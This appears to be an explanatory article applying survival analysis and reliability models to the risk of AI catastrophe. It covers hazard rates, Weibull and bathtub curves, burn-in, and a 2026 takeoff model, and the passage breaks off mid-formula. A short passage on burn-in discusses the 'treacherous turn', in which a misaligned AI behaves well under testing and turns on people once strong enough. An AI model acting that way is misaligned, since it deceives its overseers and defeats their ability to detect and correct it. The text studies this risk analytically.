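# Survival analysis and reliability models applied to the hazard of AI catastrophe

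## What is a hazard rate, and how does it apply to AI catastrophe?

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies how long it takes for an event to happen, such as a patient's death, a pump's breakdown, or a borrower's default. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that the event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Engineers call the same mathematics reliability theory. According to *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, its main early users were nineteenth-century maritime and life insurers, who needed it to set profitable premiums. More recently, a few researchers have applied these methods to human extinction and the danger from advanced AI.

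An AI catastrophe here means an irreversible loss of human control over AI, or a comparably permanent disaster. The mathematics depends on the permanence because, in NIST's usage, only things that can fail just once have a hazard rate. A machine that is repaired and restarted has a "repair rate" instead. A catastrophe in this sense can therefore happen at most once, and an AI accident from which people recover does not count as one, however much harm it does.

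### From a hazard to a probability and back

The survival function S(t) is the probability that no catastrophe has happened by time t. It starts at 1 and never rises. The hazard rate h(t) is how fast S(t) is falling at time t, divided by S(t). NIST compares the hazard rate to a car's speedometer, which may read 45 miles an hour at one instant and something else the next. Extending that comparison, the cumulative hazard H(t), which is the hazard rate added up from time 0 to time t, is like the distance on the odometer.

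A short derivation connects the three. To survive until just after time t, the world has to survive until t and then get through a brief further interval dt. The chance of a catastrophe in that interval is about h(t) × dt, so

S(t + dt) = S(t) × (1 − h(t) dt).

Rearranging gives dS/dt = −h(t) S(t). Dividing both sides by S(t) turns the left side into the rate of change of ln S(t), the natural logarithm of survival, which therefore falls at exactly the rate h(t). At time 0 survival is 1 and its logarithm is 0. Adding up from there gives ln S(t) = −H(t), or

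S(t) = e^(−H(t)).

The probability of catastrophe by time t is whatever remains, 1 − e^(−H(t)).

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of how fast AI companies should develop stronger systems, gives the example of a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year. The cumulative hazard is 0.12, so the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. This is slightly less than 12 percent because each month's hazard applies only if no catastrophe has happened yet. Conversely, a probability P corresponds to a cumulative hazard of −ln(1 − P), so a 75 percent risk corresponds to ln 4, or about 1.386. Gan takes the 75 percent figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that example, it is the risk over 18 months of full-speed development, from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outdoes top experts at virtually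 every cognitive task.

When the hazard rate is small, it nearly equals the probability of catastrophe over one unit of time, so the two are easy to confuse. At the end of Gan's full-speed scenario, the hazard reaches 1.20 per month, which is possible for a rate but too high to be a probability. If the hazard stayed at that level for a month, the probability of catastrophe in that month would be about 70 percent.

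Analysts use hazards because, unlike probabilities, they can be added. Two successive periods that each carry a 75 percent risk have a combined cumulative hazard of 2.77, which corresponds to a total risk of 94 percent. Hazards from separate sources add in the same way. The AI Futures Project has suggested capping the existential risk each frontier company may run, for example at 1 percent a month. If three companies each ran that risk for a year, their cumulative hazard would be 0.36, which corresponds to a 30 percent chance of catastrophe.

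Converting a probability into a hazard rate also requires a time period. Gan cites a 2022 forecast by the group Samotsvety of a 25 percent chance of takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. Spread evenly over 78 years, that is a hazard of about 0.004 a year. The AI Futures Project's forecast of 75 percent over 18 months averages 0.92 a year. The probabilities differ by a factor of three, but the rates differ by a factor of 250. Much of that gap probably comes from differences in the questions rather than disagreement about AI, since the first period starts in 2022 and the second starts only once AI has automated software engineering.

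### Constant hazard

The simplest hazard curve is flat. If the hazard is always λ, the cumulative hazard is λt and survival is e^(−λt), the exponential curve. To illustrate, a dangerous imaginary world could have a constant hazard of 0.10 a year and a safer one 0.005. These numbers are not anyone's estimates.

| | Dangerous world | Safer world |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard rate, per year | 0.10 | 0.005 |
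| Catastrophe within 1 year | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe within 10 years | 63% | 4.9% |
| Catastrophe within 50 years | 99.3% | 22% |
| Median time to catastrophe | 6.9 years | 139 years |

A constant hazard is memoryless, meaning that the time already survived does not affect the chance of surviving any further period. The chance of surviving t more years, given survival for s years so far, is e^(−λ(s + t)) divided by e^(−λs), which equals e^(−λt) and does not depend on s. In the dangerous world, the risk for the coming year is 9.5 percent at the start and still 9.5 percent after thirty years without a catastrophe. NIST's *Exponential* notes that the exponential is the only distribution with a constant failure rate, so no other survival curve has this property.

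NASA's *Risk Failure Probability and Failure Rate* uses a standard example, land in a "100-year floodplain", where the hazard is one flood per hundred years. Over ten years the cumulative hazard is 0.1 and the chance of at least one flood is 9.5 percent. The hazard stays the same however long the land has gone without a flood.

There is little reason to expect the hazard from AI to be constant, given how quickly the systems change. A constant-hazard model is still useful because, as NIST notes, a series of short constant segments can approximate any hazard curve. When the hazard steadily rises or falls, engineers usually use the more flexible Weibull family of distributions.

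### Which clock?

A hazard rate is the chance of an event per unit of exposure, which can be measured in calendar time or in something else, such as hours of use. In a NIST example, about 30 percent of car fuel pumps fail by 4,000 hours of use, which takes five years at 800 hours a year. Someone who drives twice as much reaches that point in half the time. Identical pumps can therefore have the same hazard per hour of use but different hazards per calendar year.

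Possible time scales for the hazard of AI catastrophe include calendar time, amount of use and capability gained. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the chance that a given interaction with an AI system causes harm may be tiny, while the chance that some interaction causes harm during the year is much higher. As an invented example, if each interaction had a one-in-a-trillion chance of setting off a catastrophe and people had a billion interactions a day, the hazard would be 0.365 a year, or a 31 percent annual risk. If use then doubled every year, the hazard per year would double each year too, even though the hazard per interaction stayed the same. A claim that the hazard is rising is therefore unclear unless it specifies the time scale.

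Medical statisticians have argued for decades about which clock to use. Chalise and Chicken (2015), in *Time Scales in Epidemiological Analysis*, compared two common choices, a patient's age and the time since the patient joined the study, across a large collection of data sets. They found that the two can give different results, and reported no consensus about which to use. The starting point also matters, unless the hazard is constant, because a constant hazard is memoryless and every starting point is then equivalent. *Modelling time to event with observations made at arbitrary times* (2011) describes a breast cancer study by Farewell and Cox, who tried counting from a woman's birth and from the birth of her first child, and found that age gave the simplest account. Farewell and Cox had cases to fit, but there are none for AI catastrophe, so the modeller has to assume a clock.

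### State hazard and step hazard

A model of AI catastrophe can include both a hazard that accumulates over time and one that accumulates as capability grows. The first, state hazard, is the danger from time spent at a given level of AI capability, since each further month gives a deployed system more chances to act against its developers' intentions. The second, step hazard, is the danger from each advance to a greater capability, when developers train a system whose properties nobody yet knows. It depends on how much capability is gained, however long the gain takes. The distinction goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), and some writers call step hazard "transition risk". Asteroids are the standard example of a state risk, used in the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*. If nobody deflects them, the chance of a strike by 2030 is higher than the chance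 of one by 2029.

The speed of an advance in capability changes the cumulative state hazard but not the step hazard. Suppose an advance takes twelve months, with a state hazard of 0.01 a month and a step hazard of 0.12 for the whole advance. The cumulative hazard is 0.24, a 21 percent risk. If the same advance takes twenty-four months, the state part doubles to 0.24 and the step part stays at 0.12, so the cumulative hazard is 0.36, a 30 percent risk. A twelve-month pause would have the same effect if the state hazard stayed at 0.01 a month during it.

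*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) generalizes this point by adding up risk over levels of technology instead of over years. If the hazard depends only on the level reached, faster progress reduces total risk or leaves it unchanged, because less time is spent at each level. If each new experiment carries a fixed risk, running the same experiments sooner doesn't change the total risk.

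That arithmetic leaves out the main reason people give for slowing down, which is that the extra time makes AI safer. In Gan's model, safety research lowers both kinds of hazard at every later level, so a month of delay adds exposure now but reduces danger later. Which effect is larger depends on how much the research lowers the hazard, which nobody has measured. It is also unclear how the danger from AI divides between the two kinds. The EA Forum entry treats AI as perhaps the clearest case of a step risk, whereas Gan assumes an even split.

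### Survival curves for humanity

Sandberg (2017) applied these tools to the human species in *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, after Dennis Pamlin suggested drawing up a mortality table for humanity like those actuaries make for individuals. In Sandberg's first model, disasters arrive at a rate λ, and each has a probability p of being large enough to kill everyone. The probability of surviving to time t is then e^(−pλt), an exponential curve that depends only on the product pλ.

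A graph of survival over time is easiest to read with the chance of survival on a logarithmic scale. A constant ongoing risk is then a straight line sloping downwards, and its steepness is the hazard rate. If the risk grows or shrinks, the line bends. A one-off transition makes the line drop vertically, because it multiplies the chance of survival by some factor at a single moment.

Sandberg concludes from this that it is best to reduce ongoing risks early. In the safer world above, halving the hazard today, from 0.005 to 0.0025 a year, gives a 78 percent chance of surviving the next hundred years. Halving it fifty years from now gives a 69 percent chance. A cut made that late would have to eliminate the hazard entirely to reach 78 percent.

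The date of a one-off transition does not affect the probability of surviving to a distant horizon, provided that it changes neither the size of the drop in survival probability nor the hazard afterwards. Sandberg allows that the size may well depend on the date, for instance because of which other technologies arrive first. He adds that a risky transition that lowers ongoing risk is better made sooner, as long as haste does not make it worse. Much of the dispute about pausing advanced AI is over whether it meets that condition.

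The mortality table never appeared. Sandberg did not think "we know enough to make a sensible mortality table" and described the outcome as more qualitative than quantitative.

### One history and no failures

Engineers face a milder form of this ignorance, which NIST describes as a paradox. A very reliable product rarely fails, so engineers testing it see few of the failures they need to show how reliable it is. More failures make an estimate more precise, so a test in which five of ten units fail is more informative than one in which two of a thousand fail. Engineers get around the shortage by testing more units, or by testing them under harsher conditions and using a model to translate the results to normal use.

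Neither remedy works well for AI catastrophe. The only data set is one human history with no AI catastrophe in it, which in statistical terms is a single unit, still running, with zero failures. A catastrophe would also end the record that anyone might learn from. Developers can stress-test individual AI systems, but there are no observed cases of a failure like those seen in tests leading to the permanent loss of human control. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) similarly concludes that, for AI risk scenarios in general, historical data are lacking and tests close to real-world conditions are intractable. Estimates of existential risk from AI therefore rest on theoretical argument and expert judgment, with no standard method, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) observes.

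We can estimate a hazard above zero even though no AI catastrophe has occurred. A strict frequentist, who equates probability with observed frequency, might estimate zero, but a Bayesian starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible answers, and updates it as evidence comes in. Here the possible answers are "worlds", hypotheses about how dangerous AI is, each with its own hazard curve.

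"The hazard of AI catastrophe" can therefore refer to two different numbers. The within-world hazard is the hazard rate if a given world is the actual one, which is 0.10 a year in the dangerous world and 0.005 in the safer one. The aggregate hazard is the average over worlds, each weighted by its probability given survival so far. For someone who initially thinks the two worlds equally likely, it starts at 0.0525 a year. The aggregate hazard describes the risk for an observer who does not know which world is real. It falls as years without a catastrophe make the safer world more probable, even though the hazard within each world stays constant.

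## What do Weibull and bathtub curves say about how a hazard changes?

A constant hazard takes one number to describe. The Weibull distribution takes two, and the second lets the hazard fall or rise over time. Its survival function is

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k).

The scale λ is now a length of time, not a rate as in the constant-hazard formula. By t = λ survival has dropped to 1/e, about 37 percent, whatever the value of k. The exponent k is the shape. The cumulative hazard is (t/λ)^k, and the hazard rate is the speed at which it grows:

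h(t) = (k/λ)(t/λ)^(k−1).

Time appears only in the factor raised to the power k − 1, so the shape alone decides whether the hazard falls or rises.

If the Weibull shape parameter k is below 1, the hazard falls, steeply at first and then more slowly. *Statistical Estimation Procedures for the "Burn-in" Process* (Barlow, Proschan and Scheuer, 1966) cites data suggesting that the integrated circuits of the time had a k of about 0.5. Falling hazards also occur in medicine. *An Investigation of the Burn-in and Related Problems* (Lawrence, 1964) gives the example of cancer patients, whose death rate from the disease declines over time.

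If k equals 1, the hazard is 1/λ forever and the Weibull reduces to the exponential curve.

If the shape parameter k is above 1, the hazard rises. The car fuel pumps in NIST's example have a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 8,000 hours. Of the pumps that last 4,000 hours, 48 percent fail in the next 4,000, compared with 30 percent of all pumps in the first 4,000. The hazard rises linearly at k = 2 and accelerates when k is above 2.

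### Ten percent in the first year

Suppose the risk of catastrophe in the first year is 10 percent, again an invented figure. The cumulative hazard is then −ln 0.9, or 0.105, after one year and 0.105 × t^k after t years, so the shape k alone determines how the risk changes after the first year.

| | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk in year 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Risk in year 2, given survival until then | 4.3% | 10% | 17.5% |
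| Risk in year 10, given survival until then | 1.7% | 10% | 39% |
| Total risk over 10 years | 28% | 65% | 96% |
| Total risk over 100 years | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With k = 0.5, the cumulative hazard grows with the square root of time, so it takes a hundred years to reach the level that a constant hazard reaches in ten, which is why 65 percent appears twice in the table. A world that has survived nine years faces only a 1.7 percent risk in the tenth year and less in every later year. Yet if it survives the tenth year, its risk over the following ninety years is 51 percent.

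These figures depend on the date from which time is counted. NIST describes a version of the Weibull with a third parameter, a waiting time during which no failure can occur, and the hazard formula applies only after it ends. For AI, the waiting time would presumably end when some system first became capable of causing a catastrophe. If k is 0.5, the risk for the coming year is 1.7 percent if that happened nine years ago and 4.3 percent if it happened one year ago. If it has not happened yet, the most dangerous year is still ahead, and the years so far belong to the waiting time.

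A theoretical argument for using the Weibull may explain its success with ball bearings and capacitors. If a system fails as soon as the first of many identical components fails, its time to failure approaches a Weibull distribution as the number of components grows. A catastrophe that could happen by any of many routes looks a bit like such a system. But the result requires the routes to be alike and independent, and routes to AI catastrophe probably share causes, such as a flaw in a training method that many developers use. The theorem also does not determine the shape parameter k, which depends on how the individual components behave near time zero.

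The Weibull is mainly a convenience here, as it often was in engineering. Lawrence complained that manufacturers assumed Weibull lifetimes for semiconductors with little statistical support. He assumed only that the failure rate falls over time. Using that assumption, the average lifetime, and one percentile (say, the time by which 5 percent of units have failed), he derived upper and lower limits on survival at any later time. These limits are wider than a fitted Weibull would suggest, but they hold for every lifetime distribution with a falling failure rate and the same average and percentile.

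### Building a bathtub

The hazard of death over a human life falls and later rises, which no single Weibull curve can do. *Bathtub and Related Failure Rate Characterizations* (Glaser, 1978) describes an initial phase in which hereditary defects cause deaths, a middle phase of chance deaths such as accidents, and a final phase in which accumulated damage becomes the main cause. Engineers who plotted the failure rates of machines found the same shape and named it the bathtub curve. According to NIST, the early phase of a product typically lasts from several weeks to a few months, and most systems spend most of their lives in the flat middle phase.

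The simplest way to produce a bathtub curve is to add the hazards from separate causes. Wang (2000) models a component that can fail in either of two ways. The next table adds three hazards, with invented numbers: an early hazard of 0.02/√t a year (k = 0.5), a constant hazard of 0.01 a year, and a wear-out hazard with k = 4 and a scale of 50 years.

| Years | Early | Constant | Wear-out | Total hazard per year |
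|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.030 |
| 4 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.020 |
| 16 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.018 |
| 25 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.024 |
| 50 | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.080 | 0.093 |

Although the early part is the largest part of the hazard at the left of the graph, it contributes a cumulative hazard of only 0.16 over the first sixteen years, the same as the low constant part.

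A falling hazard plus a rising one makes a bathtub only if the fall is faster than the rise at first. Wang lists a model by Hjorth with the hazard δt + θ/(1 + βt). At time zero the first term rises at the rate δ and the second falls at the rate θβ, so the total dips only if δ is smaller than θβ. Otherwise the total rises from the start, which hides the fall in the second term. If growing capability adds to the hazard from AI quickly enough, it could likewise hide an early fall in some other part of the hazard. Mixing different kinds of unit can also produce a bathtub. *Bathtub shaped failure rates from mixtures* (Wondmagegnehu, Navarro and Hernandez, 2005) shows this for two populations whose own hazards never fall.

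### Burn-in

Manufacturers often run new units for a while before shipping them, so that the weak ones fail in the factory. This practice, called burn-in, makes use of the left side of the bathtub curve, where the failure rate starts high and then falls. Barlow and colleagues explain that high early failure rates may come from a small percentage of defective items among many sound ones, and that burn-in removes the defective ones.

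Whether burn-in helps depends on the Weibull shape parameter, k. Take units whose risk of failure in their first year is 10 percent. If k is 0.5, a year of burn-in cuts the risk in the first year of service to 4.3 percent. If k is 1, the risk stays at 10 percent, and burn-in only destroys a tenth of the stock. If k is 1.5, burn-in raises the risk to 17.5 percent, because customers receive worn units. Semiconductors were good candidates for burn-in. Lawrence reports that ARINC Research tested 10,300 individual devices, with about 200,000 measurements, and could not detect any wear-out. Researchers disagreed somewhat about the start of the curve, since one researcher's data showed a failure rate that first rose and then fell.

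Burn-in can also put an upper limit on the remaining hazard. Barlow and colleagues give an invented example in which ten items are tested and six fail, at times 4, 9, 11, 18, 27 and 38. They calculate with 95 percent confidence that the hazard at time 38 is no more than 0.041 per unit of time. The calculation assumes only that the hazard was never lower during the test than at its end, so it does not need the Weibull formula. Without that assumption, the limit no longer holds, and a long record of safe operation is compatible with a high hazard today. The assumption is doubtful for AI, because the systems running at the end of any long period are much more capable than those at the beginning.

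AI developers do something similar to burn-in when they test a model before release and retrain it if it fails. But nobody can test the whole world this way, because a failure during the test would itself be the catastrophe.

A second difficulty is that an AI system that can distinguish a test from real use might fail at a different rate in each, whereas a weak solder joint fails at the same rate whether or not an engineer is watching. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes a "treacherous turn", in which a misaligned system behaves well while it is weak and acts against people only once it is strong enough to succeed. Such a system would pass burn-in, and its hazard would rise afterwards. This argument is theoretical, but it is why surviving a test may be weaker evidence of reliability for an AI system than for a transistor.

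### How common are bathtub curves?

NIST's handbook says that people have repeatedly found bathtub curves in a wide variety of mechanical and electronic components. But in their 1978 report *Reliability-Centered Maintenance*, F. Stanley Nowlan and Howard Heap of United Airlines described six patterns in how the chance of failure changes with an item's age. NASA's *Reliability-Centered Maintenance Guide for Facilities and Collateral Equipment* (2008) lists United's figures alongside those from two later studies. The percentages are shares of equipment, not of failures.

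| Pattern | United Airlines, 1968 | Swedish study, 1973 | US Navy, 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bathtub | 4% | 3% | 3% |
| Constant or slowly rising, then wear-out | 2% | 1% | 17% |
| Slowly rising, no clear wear-out age | 5% | 4% | 3% |
| Low when new, then a quick rise to a constant level | 7% | 11% | 6% |
| Constant | 14% | 15% | 42% |
| Early failures, then constant or slowly rising | 68% | 66% | 29% |

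Full bathtub curves are rare in all three studies. An early fall in the hazard with no later rise is common, but only 4 to 6 percent of the civilian equipment and 20 percent of the Navy's shows a distinct wear-out age.

Reliabilityweb's *U.S. Navy Analysis of Submarine Maintenance Data* attributes the Navy's smaller share of early failures to thorough testing and running-in before ships enter service, and part of the extra wear-out to corrosion at sea. A hazard curve therefore depends on testing and environment as well as design, so a curve from one setting may not apply to another.

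Whether an item wears out at a predictable age also depends on its complexity. NASA associates wear-out with simple items such as tires and brake pads, which tend to fail for the same reason at about the same age. A complex item has hundreds of parts that fail for different reasons at different ages, and it rarely has a pronounced wear-out age.

NIST's account and the airline figures conflict less than they appear to. The reliability magazine HotWire points out that the bathtub curve describes a whole population of products, not a single item. A population that mixes items that fail early, items that fail at random and items that wear out can have a bathtub curve even if few of the items do. *Failure probability curves*, published by STLE, a society of lubrication engineers, notes that adding those three patterns together would attribute 82 to 84 percent of failures to a bathtub curve. It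 rejects that count because an item follows the curve only if its failure rate is high both when it is new and when it is old.

The stricter count is the relevant one for AI catastrophe because there is no population to pool. It gives little reason to expect a bathtub curve by default.

### Which parts of the curve could AI have?

An early hazard has the most support, though all of it is by analogy. *Hazard functions in reliability analysis*, a help page from the statistical software company Minitab, uses computer programs as an example of a falling hazard, since errors are more likely soon after a program's release than later. The equipment studies also show that early failures are common. A similar pattern seems plausible for AI models. In its first weeks, a new model gets far more users and far stranger requests than its developers could test it with, so many of the flaws they missed should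 be found quickly.

But that reasoning concerns ordinary faults. We can only conjecture that a flaw capable of causing a permanent loss of control would appear on the same schedule, and the possibility of a treacherous turn is a reason to doubt it.

NIST recommends the constant-hazard model when failures are triggered by outside events that arrive at a constant rate, such as cosmic rays. Attempts to steal or misuse AI systems could be such events if the number of attackers and their opportunities stayed about the same, though it is hard to check whether a background hazard is steady.

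The wear-out phase is the most speculative. The protection around an AI model could decay even though its parameters stay the same. Attackers may learn how to get past its filters, reviewers may stop paying attention to alarms that are nearly always false, and organisations may come to depend on systems they would once have been willing to switch off. The Navy's corrosion is a loose parallel because the harm there also comes from the surroundings, but it is not evidence of how fast AI safeguards erode, or of whether the erosion would raise the hazard of a catastrophe by much.

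The hazard might instead follow an upside-down bathtub curve, described by Glaser, in which it rises, levels off and then falls. Engineers see this shape when they test items under abnormally high stress. The hazard from AI would follow it if capabilities advanced faster than safeguards for a time and the safeguards then caught up. Equipment surveys can't show which shape is more likely for AI, because AI systems keep gaining new abilities, whereas a pump keeps the same design as it ages.

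### New models and the start of the curve

Developers replace AI models often, and each replacement may start a new phase of early failures. Some evidence from machines supports this. NASA notes that a scheduled overhaul often increases the overall failure rate, because it introduces early failures into a system that had been stable. According to Reliabilityweb, airlines had reason to suspect this by 1961, when a joint task force with the US Federal Aviation Administration concluded that reliability and control of overhaul periods were not necessarily linked. Aviation Week's *Aircraft Reliability* suggests that the failure curve of modern, heavily computerised aircraft is now a "worn sawtooth" instead of a bathtub, although this is one author's sketch and not a survey.

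The effect on total risk can be large. Suppose again that a model carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe in its first year and that its hazard falls with k = 0.5.

- If developers keep the same model for ten years, the total risk is 28 percent.
- If they replace it every year with an equally dangerous one, every year carries a 10 percent risk and the total is 65 percent, the same as with a constant hazard.
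- If they replace it every three months, the total is 88 percent.
- If they release a new one every year and leave all the old ones running, the total is 91 percent.

In each of these cases, every model's hazard falls throughout. Someone who looked at one model at a time would see steady improvement while the hazard for the world stayed level or, in the last case, rose.

The calculation assumes that developers learn nothing from one model to the next. If each yearly replacement starts with half the hazard of its predecessor, the ten-year risk is 19 percent, lower than for the model that was never replaced. If each starts with 20 percent more hazard because it is more capable, the risk is 94 percent. The change in starting hazard therefore matters more than how often the curve restarts, but nobody has measured that change for catastrophic risk. A restart also resembles a step hazard, except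 that the new model's danger is spread over its first months instead of arriving all at once.

### Falling hazards and reliability growth

People often say that a technology gets safer as engineers learn from its failures. A falling hazard before a single fatal event is a different process, although the same formula can describe both.

In a system that engineers repair and restart, learning from failures lowers the number of failures per unit of time, which NIST calls the repair rate. Engineers call this improvement reliability growth.

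The best-known pattern comes from J. T. Duane of General Electric. In 1964 he plotted the failures of several kinds of equipment under development against total running time, and found that the average number of failures per hour fell along a straight line on logarithmic scales. Larry Crow, working for the US Army, later turned this into a probability model in which the expected number of failures by time t is proportional to t^k. The failure rate is then proportional to t^(k−1), like the Weibull hazard. But the Weibull hazard describes a unit that has not yet failed, while Crow's model describes a system that engineers try to fix after each failure. With k = 0.5 and ten failures in the first month, they should expect about four in the second month and between one and two in the tenth, for a total of about 32 over the ten months.

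Jelinski and Moranda (1972) assumed that a program starts with a fixed number of faults, that each fault adds the same amount to the failure rate, and that programmers remove one fault perfectly after each failure. A program with 20 faults, each adding 0.01 failures a day, starts at 0.20 failures a day and is down to 0.15 after five repairs. The rate stays constant between failures, even over a month without any, because nobody has found a fault to fix.

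Littlewood and Verrall (1973) dropped the assumption of perfect repair, since a fix can introduce new faults. In their model, the failure rate after each repair is random and tends to be lower than the one before, but may be higher. The failure rate an observer expects falls after repairs and also during quiet periods, even though the program does not change then, because a long period without failures makes it likelier that the last repair went well. The aggregate hazard of the dangerous and the safer world falls in the same way.

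These models all assume that the system and its engineers can carry on after a failure. That would not be true of an AI catastrophe, so the models fit only non-fatal incidents. A developer could count how often users get around an AI model's safeguards, or how often an AI agent deletes files it should have kept, fix each cause, and see whether the counts follow Duane's line. The counts would have to be per use, since growing use alone would raise the number of incidents per year.

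Even a clear drop in such incidents would be relevant to the hazard of catastrophe only if the two share causes. If the flaws that cause everyday incidents could also cause a loss of control, fixing them lowers both rates. But if a catastrophe would come from abilities that weaker systems lack, the incident rate could fall for years while the hazard of catastrophe rises.

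## What hazard curves do current models of AI catastrophe assume?

The most detailed current model of AI catastrophe, which the economist Li Gan published in November 2026, assumes that the hazard rises as AI gains new abilities. It covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, from automated software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts. Other models cover centuries, and in some of them the hazard rises and later falls. The long-run probability of catastrophe depends heavily on that fall, so it matters whether something in the model causes the fall or the modeller assumed it.

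### The takeoff hazard, step by step

Gan measures capability with an index F, which is 0 at the start of the takeoff period and 1 at the end. The hazard rate depends on the level of capability, the speed at which it is growing, and what safety researchers have learned so far:

h(t) = [a(F) + b(F) × v] × e^(−Q).

Here a(F) is the state hazard per month at capability F, b(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, v is the units of capability gained per month, and Q is the stock of safety knowledge. If developers pause, v drops to zero and the hazard from capability gains disappears, but the state hazard continues.

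Q is scaled so that adding ln 2, or about 0.69, halves the hazard at a given capability and speed. In Gan's scenario, an AI company normally uses 5 percent of its computing power for safety research, which adds 0.086 to Q each month. Each month's research lowers every later hazard by 8.3 percent, which halves it about every eight months. In the baseline version, this knowledge never goes out of date, so research on early models protects equally well against much stronger ones.

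Meanwhile, capability growth accelerates. Computing power doubles every six months, so it grows eightfold over a full-speed takeoff of 18 months. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so this growth makes research 2.8 times as fast. He also assumes that the models at the end do research ten times as fast as those at the start. Together, these assumptions make v rise 28-fold, and capability crosses the upper half of its range in the last three months.

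Finally, Gan scales the curve by setting the total risk at full speed to 75 percent, a cumulative hazard of 1.386. Half of that hazard is state hazard and half is step hazard, and three quarters of the total falls in the upper half of the capability range. His formulas then give the following figures.

| | Start | Half of capability range (month 15) | End (month 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| State part per month, before safety knowledge | 0.0024 | 0.20 | 2.8 |
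| Step part per month, before safety knowledge | 0.0024 | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| Share remaining after safety knowledge | 100% | 27% | 21% |
| Hazard rate per month | 0.0047 | 0.11 | 1.20 |
| Risk of catastrophe so far | 0% | 29% | 75% |

The hazard rate rises about 255-fold in a year and a half, because the hazard per unit of capability rises ninefold and the company gains capability 28 times as fast. A Weibull curve with the same share of its cumulative hazard in the last three months would need a shape parameter k of about 8, compared with 1.5 for NIST's fuel pumps. Safety knowledge removes almost four fifths of the hazard by the end, but at full speed the hazard never falls.

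### Where the 75 percent comes from

The 75 percent is a judgment from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026). The group describes itself as highly uncertain about how fast takeoff will be and how hard alignment is, and gives its numbers "for the sake of example". In the example, outside assessors estimate that a full-speed takeoff carries a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover, and that the risk could fall to around 40 percent, with the United States still ahead of China, if the government capped the risk each company may run.

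The cap of 1 percent a month per company comes from the same example. A 40 percent risk is a cumulative hazard of 0.51. Dividing that among three companies over 18 months gives each a hazard of 0.0095 a month, or roughly 1 percent. If the rules stretched the takeoff to 30 months, the average would be nearer 0.6 percent. The AI Futures Project treats the 1 percent as an average and would set a higher maximum for any single month, since the early months are probably less dangerous. It also concedes that 1 percent is enormous by the standards of other industries. US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

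Gan also uses the 40 percent to work out how much safety research lowers the hazard. He represents the capped regime as an initial twelve-month pause in the growth of computing power. The pause adds 0.018 to the cumulative hazard. For the total to be 0.511, the knowledge gained must shrink the remaining 1.386 to 0.493, which happens if research removes 8.3 percent of later hazard each month. The productivity of safety research in the model is therefore a second judgment by the AI Futures Project, expressed in different units. The other two settings, the even split between state and step hazard and the three-quarters share, have even less support. Gan (2026) lists them as assumptions in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a companion paper on pauses agreed between countries.

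Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher gave a lower figure, 5 to 10 percent, though the surveys did not ask about this 18-month period. A lower figure scales the curve down without changing its shape. With a total risk of 25 percent, every hazard rate in the table would be about a fifth as large.

Results stated as proportions are therefore more robust than results stated as probabilities. Another companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), studies a rule that moves computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early in the takeoff. The rule cuts a starting risk of 75 percent to 51 percent, and a starting risk of 25 percent to 14 percent, removing about half of the cumulative hazard in both cases. That proportion still depends on the assumed productivity of safety research.

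### Learning first, then developing

An early pause helps a lot in this model because most of the hazard comes late and knowledge gained early lasts. At the start, a month of research at the usual rate removes 0.119 from the cumulative hazard still ahead, while exposure during that month adds only 0.002. By month 16, a month of waiting adds more hazard than the research removes, because the current AI system is much more dangerous and little of the takeoff remains.

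Gan's main policy, "learn-then-replay", puts the whole pause at the beginning. For twelve months the company uses all its computing power for safety research and does not advance capability. During that time the hazard consists only of the state part, which starts at 0.0024 a month and falls as knowledge builds up. By the end of the year the company's computing power has quadrupled. It can then repeat the original 18-month path, a year late, with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. The rest goes to safety research, and customers get nothing until the takeoff ends in month 30. When development restarts, the step part returns and doubles the hazard, which then keeps rising.

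The policy has to meet two limits. No stage of capability may arrive more than a year late, in case a rival country catches up, and the hazard may never exceed 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. Learn-then-replay meets both limits as long as safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as the fitted value. At 0.69, the company has cut the final hazard by a factor of about 115, the hazard reaches its limit just as the takeoff ends, and the total risk is 8 percent. At the fitted productivity, the total risk is 2 percent. Below 0.57 times the fitted value, no policy can meet both limits, because even 30 months of the fastest possible learning would not make the final model safe enough. Gan does not settle whether any policy can meet both limits between 0.57 and 0.69.

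The total risk is only 8 percent because the hazard is far below its ceiling for most of the 30 months. A hazard that stayed at the ceiling of 0.0492 throughout would give a 77 percent risk.

The result also depends heavily on how well early lessons carry over. If half of the knowledge became useless between the weakest and the strongest model, learn-then-replay would need safety research to be more productive than the fitted value. The possibility of a treacherous turn is one reason to fear such a loss of knowledge. If safety research teaches nothing, slowing down can do harm. Gan considers a rule that stretches the takeoff to 30 months by reserving most computing power for customers and safety research. When the research is useless, this rule raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points because the world spends longer with each dangerous model.

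### A hazard that rises and falls over centuries

Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider a much longer period, and technology in general. In their simplest model, the hazard depends only on the level of technology, so humanity can survive indefinitely only if the hazard eventually falls towards zero as technology advances. They acknowledge that this model gives no reason to expect such a fall.

Their second model supplies one. The hazard rate is

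h = c × A^α × x^β,

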